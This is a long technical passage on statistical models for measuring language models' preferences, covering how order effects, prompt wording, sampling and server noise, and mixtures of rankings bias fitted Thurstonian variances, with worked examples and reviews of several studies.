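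Psychometricians have used simulations to test parameter recovery for small sets of stimuli. Mackay and Chaiy (1982), in *Parameter Estimation for the Thurstone Case III Model*, simulated comparative judgments and found that three estimation criteria differed significantly in how well they recovered the parameters of Case III and Case V. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, recommend a new simulation for each application. In earlier work with seven stimuli, 100 respondents were enough for some Thurstonian models but not for others. Results for one set of true parameter values also may not hold for another. The sample sizes from this literature don't transfer directly to 500 outcomes and a sparse set of pairs.

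A test–retest comparison uses two independent sets of real answers. The researcher fits each set separately and correlates the logarithms of σ, so the choice of unit doesn't matter. With a standard error of 37% on each σ, the expected correlation is about 0.2 if the true standard deviations typically differ by 20%, and about 0.8 if they differ by a factor of two. Asking about the same pairs again measures only sampling error. Giving each outcome a new set of opponents the second time is a stricter test, because σ should stay about the same if it is a property of the outcome but change if it reflects a few peculiar pairs.

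A profile likelihood shows how much the data constrain a single outcome's variance. The researcher fixes σ at a series of values, refits the other parameters each time and plots the best log-likelihood. Values whose log-likelihood lies within 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95% interval. In the rough calculation above, doubling σ for a typical outcome would lower the log-likelihood by about 1.8 with adaptive sampling and by nearly 10 with random pairs.

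*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a different parameter, the preference of language-model judges for elaborate answers. Since each answer had its own quality score and a fixed style, changing the quality scores could offset any change in the style coefficient. The likelihood profile was exactly flat in all 48 data sets, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons did not help. Presenting the same content in two styles did help, raising the difference in log-likelihood from zero to 172.7. Choice data usually give at least some information about the variances in a Thurstonian model, but here too, choosing better pairs can achieve what many more answers about close pairs would not.

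A prior that pulls the variances towards a common value is a compromise between the equal-variance and free-variance models. For example, the analyst can assume that the logarithms of σ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. Setting τ to zero gives the equal-variance model, and increasing it brings the model closer to the free-variance one. If an estimate has a standard error of 37%, the prior leaves it at about a quarter of its original distance from the average when τ is 0.2, and at about four-fifths when τ is 0.7.

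The analyst can also estimate τ, and 500 outcomes may determine it reasonably well even when each σ remains uncertain. An estimate close to zero would favour a single noise scale. If τ is large, an individual outcome's fitted σ could still depend more on the prior than on the answers, so the analyst should refit with a different prior and report how much that σ changes.

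## Whether a fitted variance shows indecision or prompt noise

An outcome's choice probabilities can be flat for two reasons, which even a precise estimate of its σ can't distinguish. The language model may be undecided, with no settled valuation of the outcome, so that its choices vary even when the prompt stays the same. Or it may answer each prompt consistently but answer different prompts differently. This second kind of variation is prompt noise if the prompts differ only in ways that leave the meaning unchanged, such as wording, labels or presentation order.

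A pooled choice share can't distinguish indecision from prompt noise. Suppose a researcher uses five wordings in both orders, which makes ten prompts, and gives a model each prompt twice. The model chooses a kayak over a horse in 14 of the 20 answers. A model that chooses the kayak with probability 0.70 on every prompt could produce this result. So could a model that always chooses the kayak on seven prompts and the horse on the other three. The second model would give the same answer to both copies of a prompt every time, while the first would do so 58% of the time.

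### Always answering "A"

Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models use order effects to express indifference when a prompt forces them to choose. On pairs without a clear favourite, GPT-4o often answers "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favours "B". Averaging over the two orders turns either pattern into a 50–50 split.

Their main example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. When the sum was $3,000, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They also found that, for a wide range of language models, utilities predict held-out choices much better when the fit averages over both orders.

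Both findings also fit a simpler explanation, in which the option listed first gets a constant bonus that decides the answer whenever the gap in utility is small. GPT-4o could then value the car well above $3,000 and still answer "A" in both orders. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that if a Bradley–Terry model has a constant order effect, averaging the choice probabilities over both orders pulls them towards one half but never changes which option is ahead. Averaging should therefore improve the ranking whether or not the language model is indifferent, so the gain in accuracy doesn't rule out this explanation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is most pronounced when two responses are close in quality, which both explanations predict.

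Varying the sum of money in small steps would help to separate the two explanations. If answering "A" in both orders means equal value, GPT-4o should do so only near a single price. If it answered "A" in both orders at $2,000 and also at $5,000, while consistently preferring $5,000 to $2,000, the car could not be equal in value to both sums.

Token probabilities can also test whether order effects only reflect indifference. If so, the effects should disappear for lopsided pairs. A constant bonus of 2 log-odds would affect every pair. With that bonus, a pair with a gap of 6 would have log-odds of 8 in one order and 4 in the other, or probabilities of 99.97% and 98.2%. Token probabilities would show this difference, which twenty sampled answers would rarely reveal.

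A researcher could also allow the answer "no preference" and check whether the pairs that used to produce "A" twice now produce that answer. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gives some related evidence from language models that judge texts. When the two candidates were identical plain texts, the judges declared a tie every time, in both orders. The order changed their verdicts only when one candidate had citation-like formatting. That result is hard to explain if order effects occur only because models have no way to declare a tie.

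Even if Mazeika and colleagues are right about indifference, their argument is about pairs of outcomes, not the σ of a single outcome. Indifference only requires two outcomes to have equal means, and their variances can be large or small. The car example suggests that the car has a fairly small σ, because it consistently beats $1,000 and loses to $10,000. An outcome with a large σ would win some trials and lose others against both amounts.

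### How an order effect becomes variance

The Thurstonian model's σ can absorb order effects, but the fitted value is then easy to misread. This weakens another defence of the model, that order effects are just part of utility variance and need no special treatment.

Suppose that x has a mean 1 unit above y, that the difference between their draws has a standard deviation of 1, and that the first position is worth 2 units. The probability of choosing x is Φ(3), or 0.999, when x comes first and Φ(−1), or 0.159, when it comes second. The average is 0.579. A researcher who knows that the gap is 1 but leaves out the order effect would conclude that the standard deviation of the difference is about 5. The error depends on the gap:

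| Gap between means | x first | x second | Average | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.994 | 0.067 | 0.530 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.159 | 0.579 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.921 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.989 | 1.8 |

The true standard deviation is 1 in every row. The same thing happens even if the language model has no randomness and only the order of the options varies. If the position bonus exceeds the gap, the model always picks the option in the favoured position, so each option's choice rate, averaged over both orders, is exactly one half.

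An order effect that is the same for every pair mainly raises the noise common to all outcomes. The fit can represent this equally well by moving all the means closer together. Cai and colleagues show that, for a Bradley–Terry model, rescaling the scores approximately reproduces the probabilities averaged over both orders, although in general no set of scores reproduces them exactly. With an order effect of 2 log-odds, small gaps between scores shrink to about 42% of their size, while large gaps shrink by only about 1.3 log-odds. An outcome compared mostly with others that have similar scores can therefore look somewhat noisier than one compared mostly with others that have distant scores, even when the order effect is constant.

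An order effect that differs between outcomes produces much larger differences in fitted σ. Suppose every outcome has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the difference between two draws has a standard deviation of 1, and the position bonus of 2 applies only to pairs that include the kayak. The kayak then beats opponents 1, 2 and 3 units below it in 58%, 75% and 92% of trials. Without the bonus, it would win 84%, 98% and 99.9%. If the kayak has equally many opponents above and below it at these distances, and every other parameter is known, maximum likelihood gives it a σ of about 2.5, although its true σ is 0.71, the same as every other outcome's.

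Order effects seem to depend on the material. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between two numbers, two first names or two fictional cities. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first option in 63% of the number comparisons and 82% of the name comparisons. GPT-5 Mini showed almost no order effect for names, at 51%, but chose the first city only 39% of the time. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 instead favored the second position when it judged pairs from the SummEval data set. Order affected its verdict in 908 cases. It chose the second position both times in 794 of these and the first position both times in only one. The questions also differed, so these figures don't isolate the cause. Still, a set of 500 outcomes that mixes pets, money and political events could easily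 contain outcomes with different order effects.

Treating order effects as part of σ also conflicts with the assumption that the draws for two outcomes are independent, because whenever the kayak benefits from coming first, the other outcome comes second. If the researcher always put the kayak first, the same bonus would raise its mean without adding to its variance. The part of σ that comes from order therefore depends on the experimental design as well as the language model.

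In the second version of the paper by Mazeika and colleagues, one plot shows that the standard deviation of utilities across language models with similar MMLU scores falls as capability rises. Some defenders also cite this plot as evidence that utility variance, including the part due to order, falls as language models grow. But the spread between models could shrink to zero without any change in the fitted σ of a single outcome. The paper's plot of average confidence is more relevant, because it shows that larger models choose the same outcome more often across orders and repeats. However, wider gaps between means would also raise confidence, so the plot doesn't show that σ fell.

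### Whether heuristics decide the answers

Critics of the method go further and argue from order effects that simple habits, such as picking a certain letter, often decide the answer, and that the underlying preferences are weak. In one of their examples, GPT-4o mini chose between saving a person from a terminal illness and receiving $30. When the money was option B, the model chose it with 68% probability. When the options were reversed, it chose to save the person with 99.999% probability.

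Averaging these probabilities suggests a weak preference for saving the person, at 66%. The log-odds of saving the person are −0.75 in one order and 11.5 in the other, so they average 5.4, and position shifts them by 6.1 either way from that average. The critics are right that position matters more than preference in this pair. But if these shifts are additive, removing them leaves a strong preference, at 99.5%.

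The published averages also limit how common such answers can be for GPT-4o. A pair in which it always gives the same letter has a confidence of 50%. Since GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3%, at most 19% of the measured pairs can be of this kind, and only if every other pair had a confidence of 100%. A habit of picking "A" therefore can't explain most of GPT-4o's choices, but it could still decide many of the close pairs, which adaptive sampling favours.

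Order and wording also cannot explain all the inconsistencies. Chawla and colleagues repeated their test of strong stochastic transitivity separately within each wording and presentation order, and found significant violations for every combination of language model and task (p < 0.01). Different variances on a fixed prompt or several preference orderings within one language model could cause such violations. The labels of the options still varied at random in these tests, so label effects may also have contributed.

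### Variation when the prompt stays the same

Repeating an identical prompt removes prompt noise. The remaining variation usually comes mostly from the random sampling of each answer, and its size depends on the temperature. The network performs the same computation at every temperature, so it would be odd to call it more undecided when the temperature is higher.

Varying answers to a fixed prompt can also come from two settled valuations that are close. If the model is undecided about the kayak, its choice probabilities should be flat across opponents of every rank, with the prompt and temperature held constant. Temperature alone can't create this pattern for only one outcome, because it divides all log-odds by the same number. When the model answers immediately with a letter, the ratio between the kayak's σ and the horse's σ should therefore be about the same at any temperature above zero.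 A stable ratio would show that the difference between the two outcomes comes from the network rather than from sampling. It would still be only weak evidence of indecision, since the network might compute smaller log-odds for the kayak for another reason, such as a vague description.

Servers also add variation. Most language models run on shared hardware, and small differences in the arithmetic can change the token probabilities for an identical prompt. Critics who repeated the question about $30 found that GPT-4o mini sometimes favoured the money by about 60 to 40 and sometimes favoured the person by about 90 to 10, a difference of 2.6 in log-odds. Calls made close together tended to return the same distribution.

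Defenders of the published results replied that they had sampled one answer at a time and had not seen this problem. Repeated runs gave them nearly identical exchange rates, and in their own trial GPT-4o mini chose to save the person more than 95% of the time. They suggested that requesting several answers in one call might have caused the problem. The critics answered that they had requested several answers per call in only one case, and that a researcher who sees only sampled letters can't detect a change in the underlying probabilities.

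Both sides could be right about their own measurements, because exchange rates depend on fitted means that combine thousands of answers, and server effects may largely cancel in them. These effects are less likely to cancel in the answers to a single pair. Suppose a server is equally likely to be in either of the two states, and the researcher collects ten answers in quick succession. The observed share of choices to save the person would have a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.15 if the answers were independent draws at the average probability of 0.65. A fit that treats them as independent will attribute some of the excess to the outcomes' variances or to gaps between their means that don't exist.

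Nondeterminism of this size is probably unusual. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that correctness differed in 0.2–4.9% of cases when the same question wording was run repeatedly with the most probable text chosen at every step. These were benchmark questions with right answers, and a small change in probability may rarely change the result on such questions. The figure could be higher for close choices between outcomes.

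### Variation between wordings

Different wordings can change an outcome's mean, its σ or both. Utilities can shift considerably between wordings even with the high correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found. If the fitted means run evenly from −3 to 3, as in the earlier rough calculation, and their correlation across two wordings is 0.95, a typical outcome's utility varies between wordings with a standard deviation of about 0.4, compared with the σ of 0.57 assumed in that calculation. Their main results use a single question wording, so these shifts affect the fitted means and not σ. If a researcher pooled several wordings, the shifts would appear in σ instead.

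*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that language models recommend, also makes the point that repeating one prompt averages over token sampling but gives no information about the effect of phrasing. It splits the variance of a response measure into parts due to token sampling, prompt phrasing, the choice of language model, changes over time, and interactions among these.

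Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, show how large a persistent effect of the question can be. They gave six language models a description of a person's preferences and asked for dollar values in two ways. One question asked for the most that the person would pay for an item, such as a flight or a hotel room. The other asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between two offers. They write each answer as

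Y = m + δ + ε

where m is the answer implied by the best-fitting utilities, δ is a persistent discrepancy that belongs to the question, and ε is sampling error. Asking again reduces the average of ε but leaves δ unchanged. With 15 answers to each question, the two methods disagreed by more than sampling error in 42–88% of comparisons, depending on the language model. In 2–12.5% of comparisons they clearly favoured opposite offers.

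These were numerical judgments on behalf of a person, not forced choices between outcomes, so the percentages don't carry over to Thurstonian fits, but the distinction between δ and ε does. A σ fitted to answers from both kinds of question would include the persistent discrepancies, which a reader could easily mistake for hesitation.

It is sometimes unclear whether two prompts are wordings of the same question. Critics changed the questions about saving lives so that each option also stated who would die. In their runs, GPT-4o's implied exchange rate fell from about six US lives per Japanese life to fewer than two. This change could be prompt noise if both versions describe the same dilemma, but if the longer version describes different states of the world, its utilities need not match. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states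 that all variants of a prompt must measure the same thing. Researchers can treat the variance between wordings as a measure of noise only if they can defend that assumption.

### Estimates of the separate parts

Blumer and colleagues come closest to measuring these parts for choices. For each kind of item, they formed 200 pairs and presented each pair in both orders with 50 paraphrases of the question, giving 20,000 comparisons per language model. They then fitted a statistical model with random effects for the wording and the pair. Wording typically accounted for 1–20% of the variance in win rates and the pair for 3–43%. They attribute the rest to sampling noise.

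The share due to wording may be an underestimate. Each language model answered each pair only once in each wording and order, so if a wording affects the choice in one particular pair, its effect looks the same as a random answer and is counted in the remainder. Blumer and colleagues found that changing the wording can make some preferences appear or disappear, which is good evidence that such effects exist. For example, they suggest that asking which item the model would select first may favour names early in the alphabet. Such an effect raises the variance of some outcomes much more than others. Their data can't show how much more, since each item appears in only two pairs.

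*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* used repeated answers and found a larger role for wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of language model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. If the wordings are a random sample of possible ones, about 62% of the variance for a typical question comes from wording and 38% from sampling. The temperature was 0.7, which makes the sampling part smaller than it would be at 1.

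Other studies similarly separate sampling variation from wording variation for other kinds of output. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance to repeated sampling and warns that researchers who ignore this part may overstate the effect of prompts. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling variation with ten random seeds on one prompt, and wording variation with 30 prompt variants at temperature 0, which keeps random draws out of the wording estimate.

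These studies show that wording and repeated sampling can both matter, but none reports how much each contributes to the variance of an individual outcome. A researcher would need that split for the kayak to explain why its σ is large.

### A design that separates the sources

To divide an outcome's variance, the researcher needs several question templates, both presentation orders for every template, and repeated answers to each resulting prompt. The free-variance model can then include a term for each source:

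P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy + uxt − uyt + a(b + cx + cy)) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here a is 1 when x comes first and −1 when y comes first, b is the order effect common to all pairs, and cx and cy are the extra order effects of the two outcomes. The shift in x's utility under template t is uxt. These shifts average zero and have variance τx², which can differ between outcomes. The variances σx² and σy² now describe only the variation that remains when the prompt is fixed.

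If the researcher pools the answers over templates and orders, the total variance of the difference is

σx² + σy² + τx² + τy² + (b + cx + cy)²

Suppose the horse and the kayak each have a σ² of 0.5, τ² is 0 for the horse and 2 for the kayak, and the common order effect is 1, with no extra effects. The total variance is then 4, and only a quarter of it comes from variation on a fixed prompt. An ordinary fit would give the kayak a large σ, although all of its extra variance relative to the horse comes from wording.

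This design doesn't have to use more answers than the usual one. Five templates, two orders and two repeats take 20 answers per pair, the same number as one template with ten repeats in each order. The repeats are necessary because a single answer per prompt can't separate a random draw from a shift specific to that template. When token probabilities are available, reading them once per prompt replaces the repeats, and reading them again for the same prompt at a different time shows how much variation comes from the server.

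The order effect is the easiest part to estimate because the order can change while the pair stays the same. Cai and colleagues prove that a common order effect is identified if the comparisons link all the items and at least one pair appears in both orders. Even without such a pair, three items that have all been compared with each other are enough. The preference for elaborate answers that Xu and colleagues studied is harder to estimate because each answer's style is fixed. An outcome's wording is also fixed, so if the phrase "You receive a kayak" itself makes a language model more likely to choose that outcome, changing only the question template cannot separate this effect from the value of a kayak. The templates should therefore vary the descriptions of the outcomes as well as the questions.

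Wording effects on single outcomes are harder to measure. Even if the researcher knew every shift uxt exactly, the estimate of τx would have a standard error of about 35% with five templates and about 13% with 30. With few templates, it is more sensible to estimate one τ for each category of outcome, such as money or animals, or to pull the individual estimates towards a common value.

Researchers can separate out the order effect using existing data. The data sets from Mazeika and colleagues and from *How AI Systems Think About Education* both include several answers in each order for every sampled pair. Refitting either data set with an order term would show how much each σ falls. If every σ falls by a similar proportion, order mainly affected the common scale. If a few outcomes lose most of their variance, an order effect specific to those outcomes was the main reason they looked noisy.

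## The case for several orderings in one model

A language model's choices can also vary because it follows different rankings on different trials. Even if each ranking is consistent, the pooled choices can look noisy or cyclic. Chawla and colleagues argue that a mixture of several orderings describes language models better than one ordering with noise added.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober give a human example. An adviser always meets her student at whichever of three places is nearest to that day's classroom. On Mondays she ranks the places A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over the term, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. The student sees a cycle, although the adviser's ranking was transitive every day.

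Mixtures of orderings can't produce every pattern. Any ordering that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z, so

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

If P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both 0.9, P(x over z) must be at least 0.8. If they are both 0.6, P(x over z) can be as low as 0.2, whereas the free-variance Thurstonian model requires at least 0.6.

Thurstonian and Bradley–Terry models also satisfy this inequality, because drawing a utility for every outcome puts all the outcomes in some order. In that broad sense, they are mixtures of orderings too. The disagreement is over whether a few distinct orderings describe the choices better than one ordering with noise.

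### Testing for a single ordering

Chawla and colleagues studied seven open-weight language models on four tasks, each with 50 items. Two tasks have right answers. They ask which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two ask which joke is funnier and which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The car dilemmas come from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected human answers online. The data cover every pair of items in four wordings and both orders.

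To measure violations of strong stochastic transitivity, the researchers ranked the items by Borda count, an item's average share of wins against all the others. For each of the 19,600 triples, with i ranked highest and k lowest, they computed

max(max(P(i over j), P(j over k)) − P(i over k), 0)

Shares of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.2, for example. The average over all triples is the deficit. Sampling error alone makes it positive, so they compared it with simulated data:

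1. They fitted a curve that gives the choice probability for each gap in Borda count. The curve can have any shape as long as it never falls and passes through one half at a gap of zero.
2. They simulated 1,000 data sets from this curve, with the same number of answers per pair as the real data.
3. They took the share of simulated deficits at least as large as the real one as the p-value.

The pooled data failed the test in nearly all combinations of language model and task. The violations also remained within each fixed wording and order. The main text gives p < 0.01 for these tests, but the appendix gives p ≤ 0.05 for all of them and 0.001 for most.

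The violations vary greatly in size. The median excess over the simulations was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on Moral Machine, or about nine percentage points per triple. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations it was 0.0002, which is statistically significant but too small to matter.

The simulated data come from a model with shared noise, which may not be the one that fits best. If Bradley–Terry scores are spread evenly from −6 to 6, a score gap of 1 corresponds to a Borda gap of 0.083 in the middle of the ranking and 0.052 at the top. The fitted curve must treat these pairs differently, although their choice probabilities are the same. Running the test on answers simulated from a Bradley–Terry model would show whether this affects the p-values.

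The option labels are a more serious problem. In Chawla and colleagues' published algorithm, the software draws two random letters for each pair and keeps them for every wording and both orders. If a language model favours one of the letters by 1 log-odds, two equally good jokes will split 73–27 in every condition. With three equally good jokes and a bias in a random direction for each pair, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. The controls for wording and order can't remove this effect, but drawing new letters for every answer would.

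### Coin flips and several score vectors

Chawla and colleagues propose a model that adds two things to Bradley–Terry. One is a probability α that a coin flip decides the contest instead of the Bradley–Terry formula. This comes from Jerdee and Newman's *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023), where they call α "luck". It would be 0 for chess, 1 for roulette and somewhere in between for poker.

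Coin flips produce upsets no matter how far apart two options are. A large variance flattens the choice probabilities of one outcome, but the result is still nearly certain when the other option is strong or weak enough. Coin flips also can't explain the violations of strong transitivity, because the choice probability still rises with the score gap when α is fixed.

Chawla and colleagues include the coin flip because language models often refuse to choose, especially in hard ethical dilemmas, and may state that they are picking at random. That is a good reason to allow for random answers, but α is the same for easy and hard pairs. A constant α is therefore wrong for a language model that answers at random only when two people seem equally deserving of protection.

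The other addition is a mixture of up to five score vectors, called components:

P(x over y) = Σ πk · [αk/2 + (1 − αk) / (1 + exp(−(θkx − θky)))]

Here πk is the share of answers that follow component k, and each component has its own scores θ and coin-flip probability. With 50 items and five components, the mixture has 254 free parameters, compared with 49 for Bradley–Terry and 98 for the free-variance Thurstonian model. A prior on the weights πk favours few components.

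Chawla and colleagues suggest that the orderings come from training. Language models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from many annotators' feedback. This explanation is plausible for moral dilemmas but less convincing for isotopes, where the researchers themselves attribute the components to persistent confusion about particular items.

### What the fits found

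Chawla and colleagues summarize each fit by an effective number of components, exp(−Σ πk ln πk). It equals 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five components share it equally. The human answers to Moral Machine have weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give about 2.6. An asterisk marks fits that converged poorly by the study's own criteria:

| Language model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Population |
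|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The human components are the easiest to interpret. The largest ranks saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals. The next largest gives priority to saving doctors, executives and other people of high status. Gemma 4 31B has a single component, which resembles the largest human one (rank correlation 0.68).

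The clearest example from a language model is Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third in two components, with weights of 29% and 12%, and 41st in the component with the most weight. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7%.

The table also contains evidence against this explanation. OLMo 3 7B has one component for half-lives, but within fixed wordings and orders its median excess deficit is 0.077, one of the largest in the study. Gemma 4 31B has one component for Moral Machine and an excess of 0.033. A single Bradley–Terry component with coin flips satisfies strong transitivity, so something else must cause the violations in these two cases, such as unequal variances or label effects specific to each pair.

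The highest counts are the least reliable. In tests on simulated data, the fitting procedure worked well with one to three true components but less well with five, especially for components with little weight. The simulated data all came from the mixture model itself, so the tests don't show how well the procedure works on data from a different process. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that, for a wide class of mixtures, even a slight error in the assumed shape of the components makes the estimated number of components grow with the data, typically up to any limit the analyst has set. The theorem does not cover paired comparisons, but it is a reason to doubt a count of 4.89 when the limit is 5. The very narrow intervals around the counts, such as 4.86 to 4.91, were calculated on the assumption that the model's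 form is correct.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that unlimited data would determine the parameters of a two-component Bradley–Terry mixture, except in rare special cases. Fang and colleagues describe identifiability for such mixtures as subtle, and the two-component result doesn't automatically extend to five components with coin flips.

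The fits also pool all four wordings, two of which assign a role, such as a professional comedian. A language model that ranked jokes one way with the role and another way without it could produce two components, even if its ranking never changed for a fixed prompt. Fitting the mixture separately to each wording and order would show whether the components remain.

### Predicting pairs the fit has not seen

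Held-out predictions are better evidence for the mixture than the component counts are, because a label effect or other peculiarity of one pair can't help predict another pair. In their five-fold test, Chawla and colleagues compared the mean squared errors of Bradley–Terry, Bradley–Terry with coin flips, and the mixture with up to five components.

The mixture matched or beat both of the others in most combinations of language model and task. It gained most on half-lives and Moral Machine, and little or nothing on jokes and populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute the small gains to the fits for those two tasks having nearly a single component. This is inconsistent with their own effective counts, which are at least 1.64 for five of the seven language models on jokes and at least 2.18 for four of them on populations. In some of these cases the mixture must have included extra components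 that barely improved its predictions.

Even where the mixture clearly does better, it has been compared only with models that have one noise scale. A free-variance Thurstonian model would also flatten the choice probabilities of an outcome like Denver, with 98 parameters instead of 254. Without that fit, we can't tell how much of the gain requires several orderings.

A single ranking can still predict most winners, as the held-out accuracy of Zhou and Ackerman's fits showed. A mixture of rankings can predict the same winners with different win rates, so this accuracy doesn't refute the mixture.

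### Which models the violations rule out

Chawla and colleagues state that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity. This is true under their definition, which requires independent and identically distributed noise. However, they also include the model of Mazeika and colleagues, which allows variances to differ and so need not satisfy strong transitivity. The aggregate test is therefore evidence against a shared noise scale, but it does not test models with separate variances.

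Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, show how much depends on identical noise. They use four dice:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

Four dice can be numbered so that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Each die is a random utility with independent noise, so even a cycle is possible when the noise has a different shape for each option. He and Natenzon's result on moderate transitivity implies that normal noise can't produce a cycle, even when the draws are correlated.

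A real cycle would therefore count against the free-variance model as well as Bradley–Terry. Chawla and colleagues give an example from Moral Machine, where GPT-OSS 20B chooses to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly prefers to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No set of means and variances can reproduce this pattern if it reflects the true probabilities.

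One example from 19,600 triples doesn't show how common cycles are. Chawla and colleagues say they also measured violations of weak transitivity, but their results table lists only violations of strong transitivity and departures from Bradley–Terry's product rule. The free-variance model can violate both strong transitivity and the product rule. A count of cycles beyond those expected from sampling error would be much more informative.

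Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, provide such a count for a different task. They asked 20 open-weight language models to choose between gambles from experiments designed to produce cycles in people. They read the answer probabilities directly, which avoided sampling error. After averaging over both orders at temperature 1, they found cycles in 330 of 6,000 triples, or 5.5%. Cycles are therefore uncommon, at least for older language models on material chosen to provoke them.

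Song and colleagues also tested the inequality that every mixture of orderings must satisfy. They tested each language model on 30 combinations of gamble set and question format. On average, the models satisfied the inequality in 25.2 combinations at temperature 0.2 and 28.1 at temperature 2. These results are weak evidence for mixtures, because any three choice probabilities between one-third and two-thirds satisfy the inequality automatically, and a higher temperature moves all probabilities towards one half. Gemma 3 27B satisfied it in only five or six combinations, and no mixture of transitive orderings, however many, can explain its failures.

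### How a mixture passes for variance

Suppose that outcome X is worth +2 in 60% of trials and −2 in the other 40%. Apart from this, the difference between X's draw and an opponent's has a standard deviation of only 0.5. X then beats nearly every opponent between −2 and 2 about 60% of the time, because only X's state on that trial matters. The table compares X's actual win rates with the best free-variance fit, assuming the same number of answers for each opponent:

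| Opponent's value | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual wins | 99% | 80% | 61% | 60% | 59% | 30% | 1% |
| Free-variance fit | 94% | 86% | 74% | 58% | 40% | 24% | 12% |

The language model has two precise valuations of X, but the fit gives X a single mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. A reader could easily mistake this for one vague valuation.

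The shape of the curve reveals the mixture. Between opponents at −1 and 1, X's actual win rate falls by two percentage points, while the Gaussian curve falls by 34. Twenty answers against each of five opponents near −1 and five near 1 would measure this fall with a standard error of about seven points, precise enough to tell the two curves apart. The step is harder to see when other noise is large. If the standard deviation of the difference is 1 instead of 0.5, the win rate falls from 66% to 51% over the same range.

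A researcher needs opponents spread across the whole range to see the step and its edges. If all of X's opponents lay between −1 and 1, X would win about 60% of its trials against each of them. The free-variance fit would then keep improving as σ grew without limit, with the mean rising by about a quarter of σ. Adaptive sampling could produce similar data because it favours close opponents, whereas a study that covers every pair would include the edges.

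Denver may be a real case of such a step. If Denver ranks third in some components and low in the rest, while the other cities keep roughly the same places in all of them, DeepSeek-R1 14B should choose Denver about 41% of the time against cities ranked anywhere from 4th to 40th. The existing answers are enough to test this directly.

A mixture also makes the utilities of different outcomes vary together, which independent draws do not. Suppose Y is always worth 1 more than X, so that it is worth +3 when X is worth +2 and −1 when X is worth −2. Y then beats X 98% of the time. A model with independent normal draws and the same means and variances predicts only 64%. But a Thurstonian model with correlated draws could also predict 98%, so this comparison can't distinguish it from a mixture. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish correlated noise from several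 orderings. A flat step or a cycle would be better evidence of a mixture, since correlated normal draws produce neither.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found the same ambiguity in reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of chatbot responses and then guide a chatbot's training. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is or which criterion they applied.

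One version of their method predicts a mean and a variance for each response and uses the free-variance Thurstonian formula. In a simulated test, options below 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 had a fixed utility, while each option above 0.8 was worth either twice its position or nothing, with equal probability. The method correctly gave the options above 0.8 high fitted variances, which are distinct from estimation uncertainty.

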